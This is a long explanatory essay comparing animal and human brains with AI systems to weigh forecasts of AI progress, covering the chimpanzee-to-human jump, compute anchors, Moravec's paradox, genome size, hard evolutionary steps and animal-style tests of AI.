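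AI Impacts says its survey only weakly supports the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. The participants weren't experts, and nobody has tried the method on species whose relative abilities are already clear, such as humans and chimpanzees. The survey also can't show what happens when a brain triples in size.

### From chimpanzees to superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares humans with chimpanzees to argue that AI progress could be very sudden. The two species are closely related and have similar brains, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the moon. A fairly small change in the brain therefore seems to have produced an enormous gain in power. AI developers can make their systems several times larger in a year and can also change the design. So AI might stay at the level of an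 animal for a long time, then pass quickly through human level and far beyond it.

One version of the argument is that larger brains alone produced human abilities, and that more computation will do the same for AI. The other, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, is that intelligence has thresholds at which a small improvement suddenly makes much more possible. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would have such thresholds in a written discussion in 2021. Yudkowsky said that people expect smooth progress from AI only because they don't yet know its history, and that it would probably have some "weird thresholds" too.

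More intelligence doesn't usually give an animal as much power over other species as humans have. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are probably cleverer than leopards, but leopards kill them. This suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other clever animals haven't reached. A forecast of sudden superhuman AI depends on there being another threshold above us, and the comparison with animals doesn't show whether there is one.

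Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, explains the jump differently. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more descendants, and the skills that helped them do so overlapped only partly with those that later made humans powerful, such as making tools, doing science and passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have failed to spread, because they brought little immediate benefit. Once conditions changed and these skills began to help, they could improve very quickly.

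AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they have reason to look now for any simple change that would make a system much more useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise more steadily than human power did. Steady progress can still be fast. In his version of gradual progress, the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years.

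Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2021 discussion, also doubts parts of Christiano's reply. Culture may become useful suddenly even if selection favours it all along. In the model where each generation keeps a share of its skills, raising that share from 90 to 95 percent doubles the number of skills a group ends up with. Developers may also overlook a simple improvement for years while their computers get faster, then see a large jump when someone finds it.

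Christiano's reply is therefore strongest against the claim that AI must repeat the human pattern. It is a weaker reason to rule out a jump, because developers can want a useful system without knowing how to build one.

### Knowledge that AI already has

The chimpanzee comparison also overstates the brain's contribution to human power, because some of that power came from cumulative culture. *Homo sapiens* appeared at least 200,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Hunter-gatherers already had sophisticated techniques, but humans gained most of their current power long after the modern brain evolved.

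Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had found the chimpanzee argument fairly convincing until he looked at these details. Part of the human jump came from a sudden growth in culture, which he doesn't expect to happen again in AI. An LLM gets much of that culture as text during its training. A model trained the same way in 1950, without the internet, would have had much less to learn from.

Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages that humans didn't. People can't join their brains together, but a developer can run more of an AI system, and its parts can communicate far better than people can by talking. These advantages are serious reasons to expect fast progress, but they come from how software works, so someone could accept them without thinking that the comparison with chimpanzees is relevant.

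Ngo also expects people to soften any jump in AI's effects, because they can do whatever the machines can't yet do. Our ancestors had no such help from a more advanced species. Yudkowsky partly agrees, and expects AI to have little effect on economic output until it is powerful enough to do without human workers. They therefore predict similar economic figures for the early years, so those figures won't show which of them is right about what happens later.

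Another reply is that better reasoning does not explain most of the jump from animals to humans. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded a company to automate work, argued this in an April 2025 interview with Patel. Erdil thinks that animals already have many of the capabilities a worker needs, including sensorimotor skill and the ability to pursue long-term goals, but that they lack language and a strong tendency to imitate, so each animal has to learn mostly from its own experience. He said a machine with all the competences of an animal might therefore already be AGI, since it could also learn from human knowledge.

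Besiroglu argues that even excellent reasoning wouldn't transform the economy by itself. In his view, the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower, and AI will similarly need new infrastructure, supply chains and products. His argument is about limits on how fast growth could follow from better AI, not on how fast AI itself could improve, so it answers the claim about sudden power more directly than the claim about sudden capability.

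### Counting the brain's operations

To predict when AI will reach human level, forecasters need to compare brains and computers in the same units. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the late 1990s by starting with the retina. He estimated that a computer would need about 1 billion instructions per second to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he estimated that matching the brain would take roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

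Moravec applied the same scale to smaller brains and predicted that robots would match lizards around 2010, mice around 2020, monkeys around 2030 and people around 2040. The hardware arrived sooner. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which went on sale in 2022, can do more than 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. By Moravec's estimate, one such chip has enough computing power to match a human brain, but robots also need software that can use that power.

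Later estimates try to include learning by counting every operation in a system's training. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation in one human childhood and youth. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, then in a billion seconds, about 32 years, it does

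10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The largest anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The other four are based on the size of the genome or on assumptions about how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. Cotra weighted the anchors, allowed for cheaper computers and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

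Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, also argued in 2022 that total training computation is a good guide to capability. He calculated it by multiplying the number of operations at each step by the number of steps in a machine's training or an animal's life, and listed brains and machines together. These are some of his estimates.

| Brain or AI system | Training operations | What it can do |
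|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | Fly, forage and find its way home |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Label photographs |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ | Play the board game Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunt, play and explore |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Use tools and plan |
| VPT | 5 × 10²² | Play the video game Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Write and answer questions |
| Human | 10²⁵ | Do all kinds of work |

Cannell predicted that AI would be about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as a human between 2026 and 2032. But his list mixes animals, which have a broad range of abilities, with specialised programs. AlphaGo used about a quarter of a cat's computation and beat the best human Go players, but it could only play Go. Cannell recognises this and says that breadth and skill each require computation. But without a way to measure breadth, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his rule.

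Comparing bees with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, raises the same difficulty. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the current boom in neural networks, used about five times a honeybee's computation, but the two have different abilities, since AlexNet could name a thousand kinds of object in photographs and a honeybee can land on a flower. Eleni Shor made a fairer comparison in 2021 by looking at a single task, learning to classify images from only a few examples. She estimated that machines matched bees with about a thousandth of the computation. Using that figure in Cotra's model would have moved its median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035, but Shor recommended a much smaller change because her estimate was very uncertain.

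Yudkowsky rejects all such comparisons. He told Ngo that people and computers both use energy, but so differently that nobody would estimate a computer's electricity bill from a person's diet. He thinks anyone who learned how the first AGI worked would stop seeing the brain as a good guide to how much computation that AGI needed. Shor's result is some evidence for this, since the two kinds of system differed by a factor of a thousand even on a simple task.

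Training an AI model has since used more computation than the estimates for a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20 times Cotra's figure and twice Cannell's. GPT-4 was useful for writing and programming but couldn't do most people's jobs.

AI systems improved greatly in the years that followed, at least in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, scores each system by how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4 a score of 3.5 minutes and found that scores had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Patel had cited a doubling time of seven months in the 2025 interview. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a score of at least 16 hours. However, there is no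 sign that anything special happened when training computation reached the level of a brain.

### From three times the neurons to eight months

The simplest version of the chimpanzee argument can be turned into a number of years. Let *R* be the ratio of human to chimpanzee neurons and *g* the factor by which the largest AI training runs grow each year. If the computation needed rises with the *k*th power of the number of neurons, the time for AI to take the same step is

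years = *k* × log *R* / log *g*

The neuron ratio is 86 / 28, or about 3.1. Besiroglu told Patel that the computation used to train the biggest models had risen by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet. An increase of 9.5 orders over the 12.5 years to April 2025 is 0.76 orders a year, or a factor of about 5.8 a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was somewhat lower, at four to five times a year.

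If computation rises in proportion to neurons, *k* is 1. But developers usually train a larger model on more data. If they increase the data in proportion to the model's size, *k* is 2, and a model three times as large takes about nine times the computation to train. The table uses the middle estimate for human neurons and both ends of Goriely's range.

| Human neurons | Ratio to chimpanzee | Time if *k* = 1 | Time if *k* = 2 |
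|---|---|---|---|
| 61 billion | 2.2 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 86 billion | 3.1 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 99 billion | 3.5 | 9 months | 17 months |

On this calculation, AI developers could repeat in about a year a change that took our ancestors millions of years. The uncertainty about neurons and the choice of growth rate make little difference. With fourfold annual growth, the middle estimates rise only to 10 and 19 months.

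The assumptions matter much more. The calculation assumes that a neuron is equivalent to a fixed amount of a neural network, and that extra neurons caused the abilities humans gained. It leaves out new wiring, longer childhoods and culture. It also requires a chimpanzee-level AI system as a starting point, which is hard to identify. GPT-3 could write an essay but couldn't pick up a stone, so it was above a chimpanzee in some ways and below it in others.

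We can roughly check this result against recent AI progress. If training runs had kept growing at 5.8 times a year from GPT-4's release to October 2026, they would have grown by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. That equals roughly three to six steps from chimpanzees to humans, depending on *k*. AI improved enormously in that time, but mostly at things it could already do a little, such as programming and mathematics. It would be hard to find three changes among those improvements as large as the one from apes to people. So although the neuron ratio is easy to turn into a date, it is a poor guide to how much capability extra computation adds.

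Besiroglu uses a different rule, based on the history of AI. He told Patel that a major new capability, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, had arrived with about every three orders of magnitude of computation. If computation grows by 0.76 orders of magnitude a year, each further capability would take about four years. He suggested that AI might still need three: coherence over long tasks, the ability to act independently and a full understanding of images and sound. These would take about 12 years if they came one at a time.

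But the growth might not last that long. Besiroglu thought in 2025 that only three or four more orders of magnitude of growth were possible before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of the world's output. That would be enough for one more capability by his rule, or for three to eight steps as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, going by the neuron count.

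## Does evolutionary history show which capabilities are hard to build?

Forecasters can use neuron counts to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but not to tell which capabilities will take longest to build. Some AI researchers have tried to infer this from when and how often each capability evolved, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Some argue that seeing and moving must be hard to engineer, because natural selection has been improving them for hundreds of millions of years. Others argue that whatever humans added to animal abilities may be the difficult part, because good eyes and clever brains evolved several times in separate groups of animals, while advanced technology appeared only once.

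### Old skills and slow computers

Researchers noticed the pattern before they had an evolutionary explanation for it. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He also thought that a flexible artificial mind would come long before flexible senses, hands or legs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), quoted Simon and added that computers had done best at logic, which people once thought uniquely human. "The sort of intelligence which we share with animals", such as recognising patterns, had proved harder to automate. But Dreyfus also counted language, which he thought might be uniquely human, among the abilities that had proved hard.

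Hans Moravec gave the evolutionary explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He wrote that the brain's sensory and motor areas contain a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He thought that reasoning feels difficult because our species is still bad at it, not because it is difficult in itself, and that seeing feels easy because everyone is superb at it.

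Ten years earlier he had blamed slow computers. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that human vision carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million dots. The standard research computer of the time needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

times too slow. He reduced this to 100,000, because a computer could skip parts of the image. In a 1991 essay, *The Universal Robot*, he put ordinary computers a million times ahead of people at arithmetic, about level with them at chess and proving theorems, and a million times behind at perception and movement.

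The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If perception is hard mainly because it takes a lot of computing, faster chips will solve the problem on a fairly predictable schedule. If it is hard because it relies on evolved designs that nobody understands, faster chips may not be enough. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed new theory, which he joked would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

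Some of the later history supports the computing explanation. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the computers available to roboticists ran at about a million instructions per second until 1990, then reached 100 million within a few years. Robots soon did things that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. Image recognition followed a similar course. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind today's neural networks in the 1980s, but the networks became good at recognising objects only around 2012, after researchers started running them on graphics chips.

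### Brooks's timetable

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks used how long each capability took to appear as a guide to its difficulty. He noted that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "the essence" he meant the ability to move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

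Some of his dates are outdated, but correcting them wouldn't affect the argument much. The table divides the 3.5 billion years using his own figures.

| Period | Length in years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First cells to first vertebrates | 2,950 million | 84% |
| First vertebrates to ancestors of the great apes | 532 million | 15% |
| Ancestors of the great apes to early humans | 15.5 million | 0.4% |
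| Early humans to today | 2.5 million | 0.07% |

If waiting time measures difficulty, the hardest steps came before there were any fish. Many of them were changes in cells, such as the evolution of the nucleus, that AI developers don't have to reproduce. Within the last 550 million years, the comparison of waiting times still favours Brooks by about 30 to 1. But a long wait can have causes other than difficulty, such as too little oxygen in the sea for large, active animals.

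Brooks considered a rival interpretation of the same timetable, that evolution sped up once it had produced symbols such as words. If so, AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own, which reacted directly to their sensors. He also thought an intelligent system needed to base its understanding on contact with the physical world. LLMs are evidence against that because they learned language and a good deal of expert knowledge from text, without bodies, although this doesn't show that they could control a robot.

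His own robots also complicate the argument, because they performed simple versions of ancient abilities, such as avoiding obstacles and locating sounds, with very little circuitry or code. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry could avoid obstacles, wander about and follow moving objects, using a control program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. Squirt, a 50-gram robot, hid in dark corners and crept out towards the source of a noise after the noise had stopped. Its program took up 1,300 bytes, about as much as a paragraph or two of text.

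Joanna Bryson writes in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that robots built by adding behaviours in this way stopped becoming more complex before they reached animal-level intelligence. One reason was that designers had to program how the behaviours took turns, which became much harder as the number of behaviours grew. Another was that some things are best learned from experience, including the quirks of an animal's own body. An evolutionarily old behaviour therefore isn't hard to build in every form. A rat avoids obstacles too, but it has to coordinate this with carrying food, listening for owls and remembering where its hole is.

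### Age, value and differences between people

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts much of Moravec's explanation but thinks a skill's age isn't enough to explain how hard it is to build. His counterexample is communication, which is very old in its basic forms, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore argues that natural selection will have produced an excellent design only if a skill is old and being better at it greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication, he says, was under little selection pressure until human culture began to develop rapidly, because an animal gains little by communicating well if the others can't. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for natural selection to have refined it much.

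The extra condition makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, because someone who already knows that computers are good at communicating can find a reason why selection on communication must have been weak. Yet it has sometimes been strong. Honeybees dance to tell their nestmates where food is, and many male birds need a good song to attract a mate.

Erdil also suggests comparing the best people at a task with the average person who has had the same training, which requires no guesses about our ancestors' lives. The further ahead the best people are, the sooner he expects AI to do the task, because he expects people to differ little in skills that selection has refined for a long time. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks chess is easier for machines than muscle control, although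 people tend to think chess is harder because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else.

Chess and mental arithmetic fit this rule well, but the biology behind it is doubtful. In 1992, the geneticist David Houle compared published measurements from many species and found that traits closely tied to reproductive success, such as the number of offspring, varied more relative to their average than traits like body size. People may also differ little at a skill because everyone has practised it for decades. Erdil tries to account for practice by comparing people with equal training, but there are no healthy adults who have never practised walking. He treats variation as one signal among several, and it probably deserves no more weight than that.

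### What the brain's numbers imply

Erdil uses a calculation to argue that the brain must still have some advantage over AI. He assumes that it has about 100 trillion connections, that each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and that each firing is worth about one operation in a computer. That gives

10¹⁴ × (1 to 100) = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

Over a billion seconds, the 32 years that Cotra also used, the brain's "training" takes

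(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) × 10⁹ = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

GPT-4's training, at about 2 × 10²⁵, was already above this range, and LLMs see far more data than any person does. Erdil reasons that if LLMs learned as efficiently as the brain, AI would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. Its methods aren't better for every task, since many LLMs can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer difficult questions about them fairly accurately. Erdil uses evolutionary history to guess which tasks the brain has better methods for.

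This reasoning depends on how much computation each neuron firing represents. If each firing is equivalent to a thousand operations rather than one, the brain performs 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations in those 32 years, and its advantage could come from computing power instead of better methods.

In the April 2025 Patel interview, Erdil and Besiroglu applied the idea to reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, so employers can use the contests to choose staff. Besiroglu said the same inference is less safe for AI. The model he thought was probably best at contest problems wasn't the best at helping people with their code.

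Patel brought up Anthropic's Claude, which was playing the video game *Pokémon Red* although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Erdil replied that Claude could probably give a player decent advice on getting through a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself. A rat that knows its way out of a maze can use that knowledge to get out. The example shows that an AI can fail to act on what it knows, and Erdil thinks the ability to do so is part of what animals have and AI lacks. But the example is poor evidence about how long the problem will last, because the following month Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the almost identical *Pokémon Blue*, with help from software that gave it extra information about the game.

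### How much of a brain fits in a genome?

Erdil thinks that evolution gave the brain its structure and its ways of learning, with only a little built-in knowledge. His reason is that the genome is too small to hold much more. A network with 100 trillion connections, at one byte each, takes up 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

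3 × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes, or 750 MB

Erdil's figure of 400 MB would be right only if the genome could be compressed to little more than half this size. When Patel put the same argument to Karpathy, he used 3 GB, which is the size of the genome stored as plain text with one byte per letter.

| Estimate of the genome | Size | How many times larger the brain's connections are |
|---|---|---|
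| Erdil | 400 MB | 250,000 |
| 2 bits per base pair | 750 MB | 133,000 |
| Patel | 3 GB | 33,000 |

Erdil's figure is too low, but his conclusion survives. On any of these estimates, DNA can't list the brain's connections one by one.

The argument somewhat complicated Karpathy's contrast between animals and ghosts. He had told Patel that a newborn zebra can run because evolution has some way of encoding the strengths of the brain's connections in DNA. When Patel pointed out how small the genome is, Karpathy agreed that it can't store them all. He said there must be "some miraculous compression", and that part of what the genome encodes must be ways of learning that take over during life.

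A weaker version of the contrast still holds. An animal begins life with a body, reflexes and ways of learning that suited its ancestors. An LLM has none of these and starts by imitating human text. Karpathy calls this stage "crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute for evolution, which developers can't repeat. Patel objected that evolution provides a way to find knowledge, while training on text provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that training on text also teaches the network general procedures, such as learning a pattern from a few examples in a conversation. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the procedures.

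A small genome does not rule out elaborate inborn skills, because a short rule can produce a large structure. The seven-word rule "Connect every cell to its nearest neighbours" can specify billions of connections. The robot Squirt hid and investigated noises using 1,300 bytes, and 750 MB would hold more than half a million programs of that length, so the zebra's ability to run could easily fit. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador started from the same limit on the genome and argued that most animal behaviour depends much less on clever learning than on inborn wiring, which the genome specifies through compact rules.

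Patel and Erdil disagreed about a similar case. Patel said that a lion can pursue a long-term goal such as catching a gazelle only because evolution built that goal in, and that it would struggle to switch to hunting lizards in the Sahara. Erdil replied that the genome doesn't contain much information, and that a person without relevant experience would do only slightly better. But a hunting instinct may not need much information, so the genome's small size doesn't rule out Patel's explanation.

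If animals owe their skills mainly to a very good way of learning, engineers who discover it might be able to give robots many capabilities at once. If animals instead rely on hundreds of inborn circuits, engineers might have to design a replacement for each one, or collect enough data for a robot to learn the same skills without them.

### Many clever animals, one technological species

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was probably a small, worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. The two lineages have since evolved large brains and image-forming eyes independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Moravec's 1978 essay describes a film of an octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl and went back to its lair several times, then pulled out the cork and ate the lobster. The film isn't a controlled experiment, but later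 research has also found that octopuses are good at learning and solving problems. Crows and ravens are another example of convergent evolution, since their brains are laid out differently from a mammal's.

If several lineages evolved similar abilities independently, those abilities probably didn't require an extraordinary accident. Moravec concluded that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume. This seems to conflict with his later claim that the oldest skills are the hard ones to build, but both could be true. A basic version of a skill might evolve easily and then improve over 500 million years. A skill could also have a simple design but take an enormous amount of computing to run.

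Moravec compared this with flight, which evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. Inventors failed for years because their engines were too weak for their weight, but within decades of the first successful aeroplanes, people were flying faster and further than any bird. Aeroplanes still can't land on a twig as birds can. Engineers found it easier to build a useful machine than to match everything an animal can do, and a useful machine is often enough for economic work.

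Only humans have developed technology that keeps improving over generations. If abilities that evolved many times are easy to build, then one that evolved only once may be hard. The human-specific capabilities would then be the main obstacle for AI, which is the reverse of Moravec's paradox.

An ability can also be rare among animals for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine. Patel told Karpathy that the writer Gwern Branwen and the researcher Carl Shulman think birds may have a brain design that would work at a larger size. But a bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly, so the design couldn't evolve to that size. Karpathy suggested that dolphins were limited because they can't make fire under water. If weight and water were the obstacles, the fact that only humans developed technology is weak evidence about how hard it is to build a machine that thinks.

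The squirrels in Sutton's example appear in the fossil record long after the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals first show up as fossils. The Cambrian period began about 540 million years ago, and the oldest known squirrels lived about 36 million years ago. Even the first mammals came some 300 million years after the Cambrian explosion. These dates undercut Patel's claim that squirrel-level intelligence appeared right after the explosion, which would suggest that it was easy for evolution to find.

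### The evidence that observers can't avoid finding

In 2012 Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a problem with using our own evolution as evidence. Suppose there are a billion planets like Earth and a technological species appears on only one. Its members will see that evolution succeeded on their planet, exactly as they would if it had succeeded on all of them. So our evolution is weak evidence that human intelligence is easy to produce. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. They disagree about how large it is because, under some theories of probability, a universe with many observers is more likely than one with few.

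Octopuses and ravens largely avoid the problem, because people could exist on Earth whether or not these animals were clever. Their cleverness is therefore evidence that such abilities evolve fairly easily, but it only tells us about evolution after their ancestors split from ours. All these animals inherited neurons, which may have originated in an improbable event that happened only once or twice.

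The timing of human evolution may provide some evidence about the human step. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter described what researchers now call hard steps, evolutionary changes that would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where such a step happens anyway, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the time available. Let *a* be the number of years between the moment when the step became possible and the moment when it happened, and *r* the number of habitable years left. If the step was hard, the chance of its happening so early is

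*P* = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

Earth may remain suitable for animals for about another billion years. The result depends on when the human step first became possible.

| Assumed starting point | Years ago | Chance that a hard step happens this early |
|---|---|---|
| Split between humans and chimpanzees | 7 million | 0.7% |
| Split between humans and dolphins | 100 million | 9% |
| Early animals with nervous systems | 600 million | 38% |

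An easy step would almost always happen early, so a small percentage is evidence that the human step was easy. The top row's starting point makes this evidence look far too strong, because whichever species first built rockets would probably have had a close relative that split off a few million years earlier. The measurement should start with the first animal of any kind whose descendants could have developed technology, but nobody knows when that animal lived. The evidence favours an easy step by about 11 to 1 with the dolphin date and by less than 3 to 1 with the earliest date.

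Researchers also disagree about whether hard steps are the right way to describe evolution. In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued from the timing of major evolutionary changes that some of these changes, possibly including intelligence, would usually take longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. They suggested that complex life had to wait for changes in the environment, such as more oxygen, and that humans evolved roughly when conditions on Earth first made it possible.

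Mills and colleagues also explain how a change can look unique without being improbable. It may have happened several times in lineages that died out, or the first species to make the change may have prevented others from making it. Humans have spread into most of the world's land habitats, so another technological species would have little chance of evolving while we are here.

Even a step that was proven hard for evolution might be easy for engineers. Natural selection can't preserve a useless intermediate stage for its later benefits, but a developer can. Developers can also start from what evolution produced. Human language may have evolved only once, but machines can learn from the trillions of words people have left. Conversely, a capability that evolved repeatedly could still be hard to engineer. Evolution tested designs on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years, and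 finding the same capability could take a search that no company could afford.

### Faces, speech and finding the way home

Some capabilities that evolved long ago have been among the easier ones to build into machines. Sheep, monkeys and some wasps recognise individual faces. In 2014, years before an LLM could write a decent essay, Facebook's DeepFace system judged whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35 percent accuracy on a standard test, compared with 97.53 percent for people.

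Erdil's two ways of predicting difficulty give different predictions for face recognition. Recognising others is old and valuable to social animals, so it should have been hard to automate. But people vary widely in how well they do it. Some remember faces they saw once years ago, while about 2 percent have serious trouble recognising people they know. Based on this variation, machines should have learned face recognition early, and they did.

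Speech is a mixed case, because understanding words is specific to humans but telling sounds apart relies on hearing that other mammals share. Chinchillas can learn to distinguish "d" from "t", and they place the boundary between the two at about the same point as English speakers. In 1972 Dreyfus thought there was unlikely to be further progress towards a machine that could type what people said, because listeners hear the same sound differently depending on what they expect it to mean. Shops were selling dictation software by the 1990s. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system made errors on 5.9 percent of the words in recorded telephone calls, the same rate as professional transcribers.

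Path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's movements, is an even clearer exception. A desert ant that loses its way in the heat soon dies, so selection for this ability must be strong, and ants have existed for more than 100 million years. Yet the calculation is simple enough that the American submarine *Nautilus* used instruments that did much the same thing when it travelled under the North Pole in 1958. An engineer therefore can't judge how complicated a skill is from its age or its importance to an animal.

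Matching photographs is much easier than recognising a friend in a crowded, badly lit room, but citing a harder task each time a machine succeeds changes the standard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader version of this complaint in AI as Normal Technology. He says that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers draw their examples from only two of the four possible groups.

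| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, picking hit songs |

Nobody writes papers about teaching a computer noughts and crosses, and few serious researchers work on problems where they expect no progress. That leaves problems like football and web search, and any list of such problems will seem to show that what is easy for people is hard for AI. Narayanan adds that people used to cite computer vision as an example of this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, but stopped after the field's 2012 breakthrough.

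He also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that has been easy to automate. The early successes were in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. Reasoning about a legal dispute requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI. If he is right, sorting capabilities into old and new is partly a mistake, because the new ones depend on the old. LLMs may have acquired some common sense from text, but it would still be part of their reasoning rather than a separate achievement.

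His criticism weakens the popular slogan more than it weakens Erdil's version. Researchers could rate a long list of capabilities for age and survival value, without looking at what machines can do, and then compare the ratings with the order in which AI acquired those capabilities. Until someone does this, the fairest test is a prediction made in advance, and Simon's is one of the few available. He expected machines to match the mind before the senses, hands and legs. He was wrong about much of what the senses do, since machines could match faces and transcribe telephone calls before they could hold an open-ended conversation. He was closer to the truth about hands. Touch is at least as old as sight, so age doesn't explain why machines learned to use cameras before touch sensors. The reason may be that the internet has billions of photographs and almost no recordings of touch.

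## Which animal capabilities do AI systems have in 2026?

A capability's evolutionary age is only an indirect clue to whether machines can have it. Researchers can also test machines directly, sometimes with tasks that psychologists designed for animals. By late 2026, the best AI systems could explore an unfamiliar game more efficiently than most people but still struggled to put a plate in a dishwasher.

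### Failing a test and lacking the capability

Tests of animal capabilities can easily mislead, as research on dogs shows. Early studies concluded that dogs lacked object permanence because they did badly at finding toys moved inside a container. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) blame the task, because the container distracts dogs and they follow it instead. They cite later studies using other measures that suggest dogs do have object permanence, though whether dogs can follow hidden movements is still disputed.

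LLMs have had a similar problem with arithmetic. An LLM receives text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 99 or 100 is a single token, so the model receives a sum like 100100100 + 999999 in irregular pieces. Models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem, so some of their early failures were weak evidence about whether they could add.

Tests can also make a system look more capable than it is. Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave without realising it. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to image classifiers that sometimes beat people at naming objects, yet fail when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The classifiers rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

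A robot has more ways to fail than a dog. Suppose it has to find a hidden ball. Let *s* be the chance that its camera gives it a good enough view, *u* the chance that it then works out where the ball is, and *m* the chance that its arm goes to the right place. Its score is

score = *s* × *u* × *m*

With *s* = 0.8, *u* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.5, the robot finds the ball only 36 percent of the time, although it understands hidden objects well. With a perfect arm, it would find the ball 72 percent of the time. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, took a similar approach in its tests. Language models controlled several robot bodies, using anything from direct motor commands to more general instructions.

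*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out that capabilities that occur together in animals can occur separately in AI. A cat that knows where a mouse has gone can also walk there, so animal experiments rarely need to test the walking separately.

### Animal tests in a virtual arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated laboratory in which a program controls a ball-shaped body and looks for food, represented by green and yellow balls. Its 300 tests, each with three variants, are based on experiments with animals and arranged in ten levels. In the first level, the program only has to move to the food. By the eighth, it has to remember food that has gone out of sight, and in the tenth it has to use objects as tools.

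More than 60 entrants in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics submitted programs to take tests they hadn't seen. The winner passed fewer than half. Voudouris and other researchers later gave 40 of the tests to 59 children aged 6 to 10. The children and the best programs did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were better at making detours and finding hidden objects.

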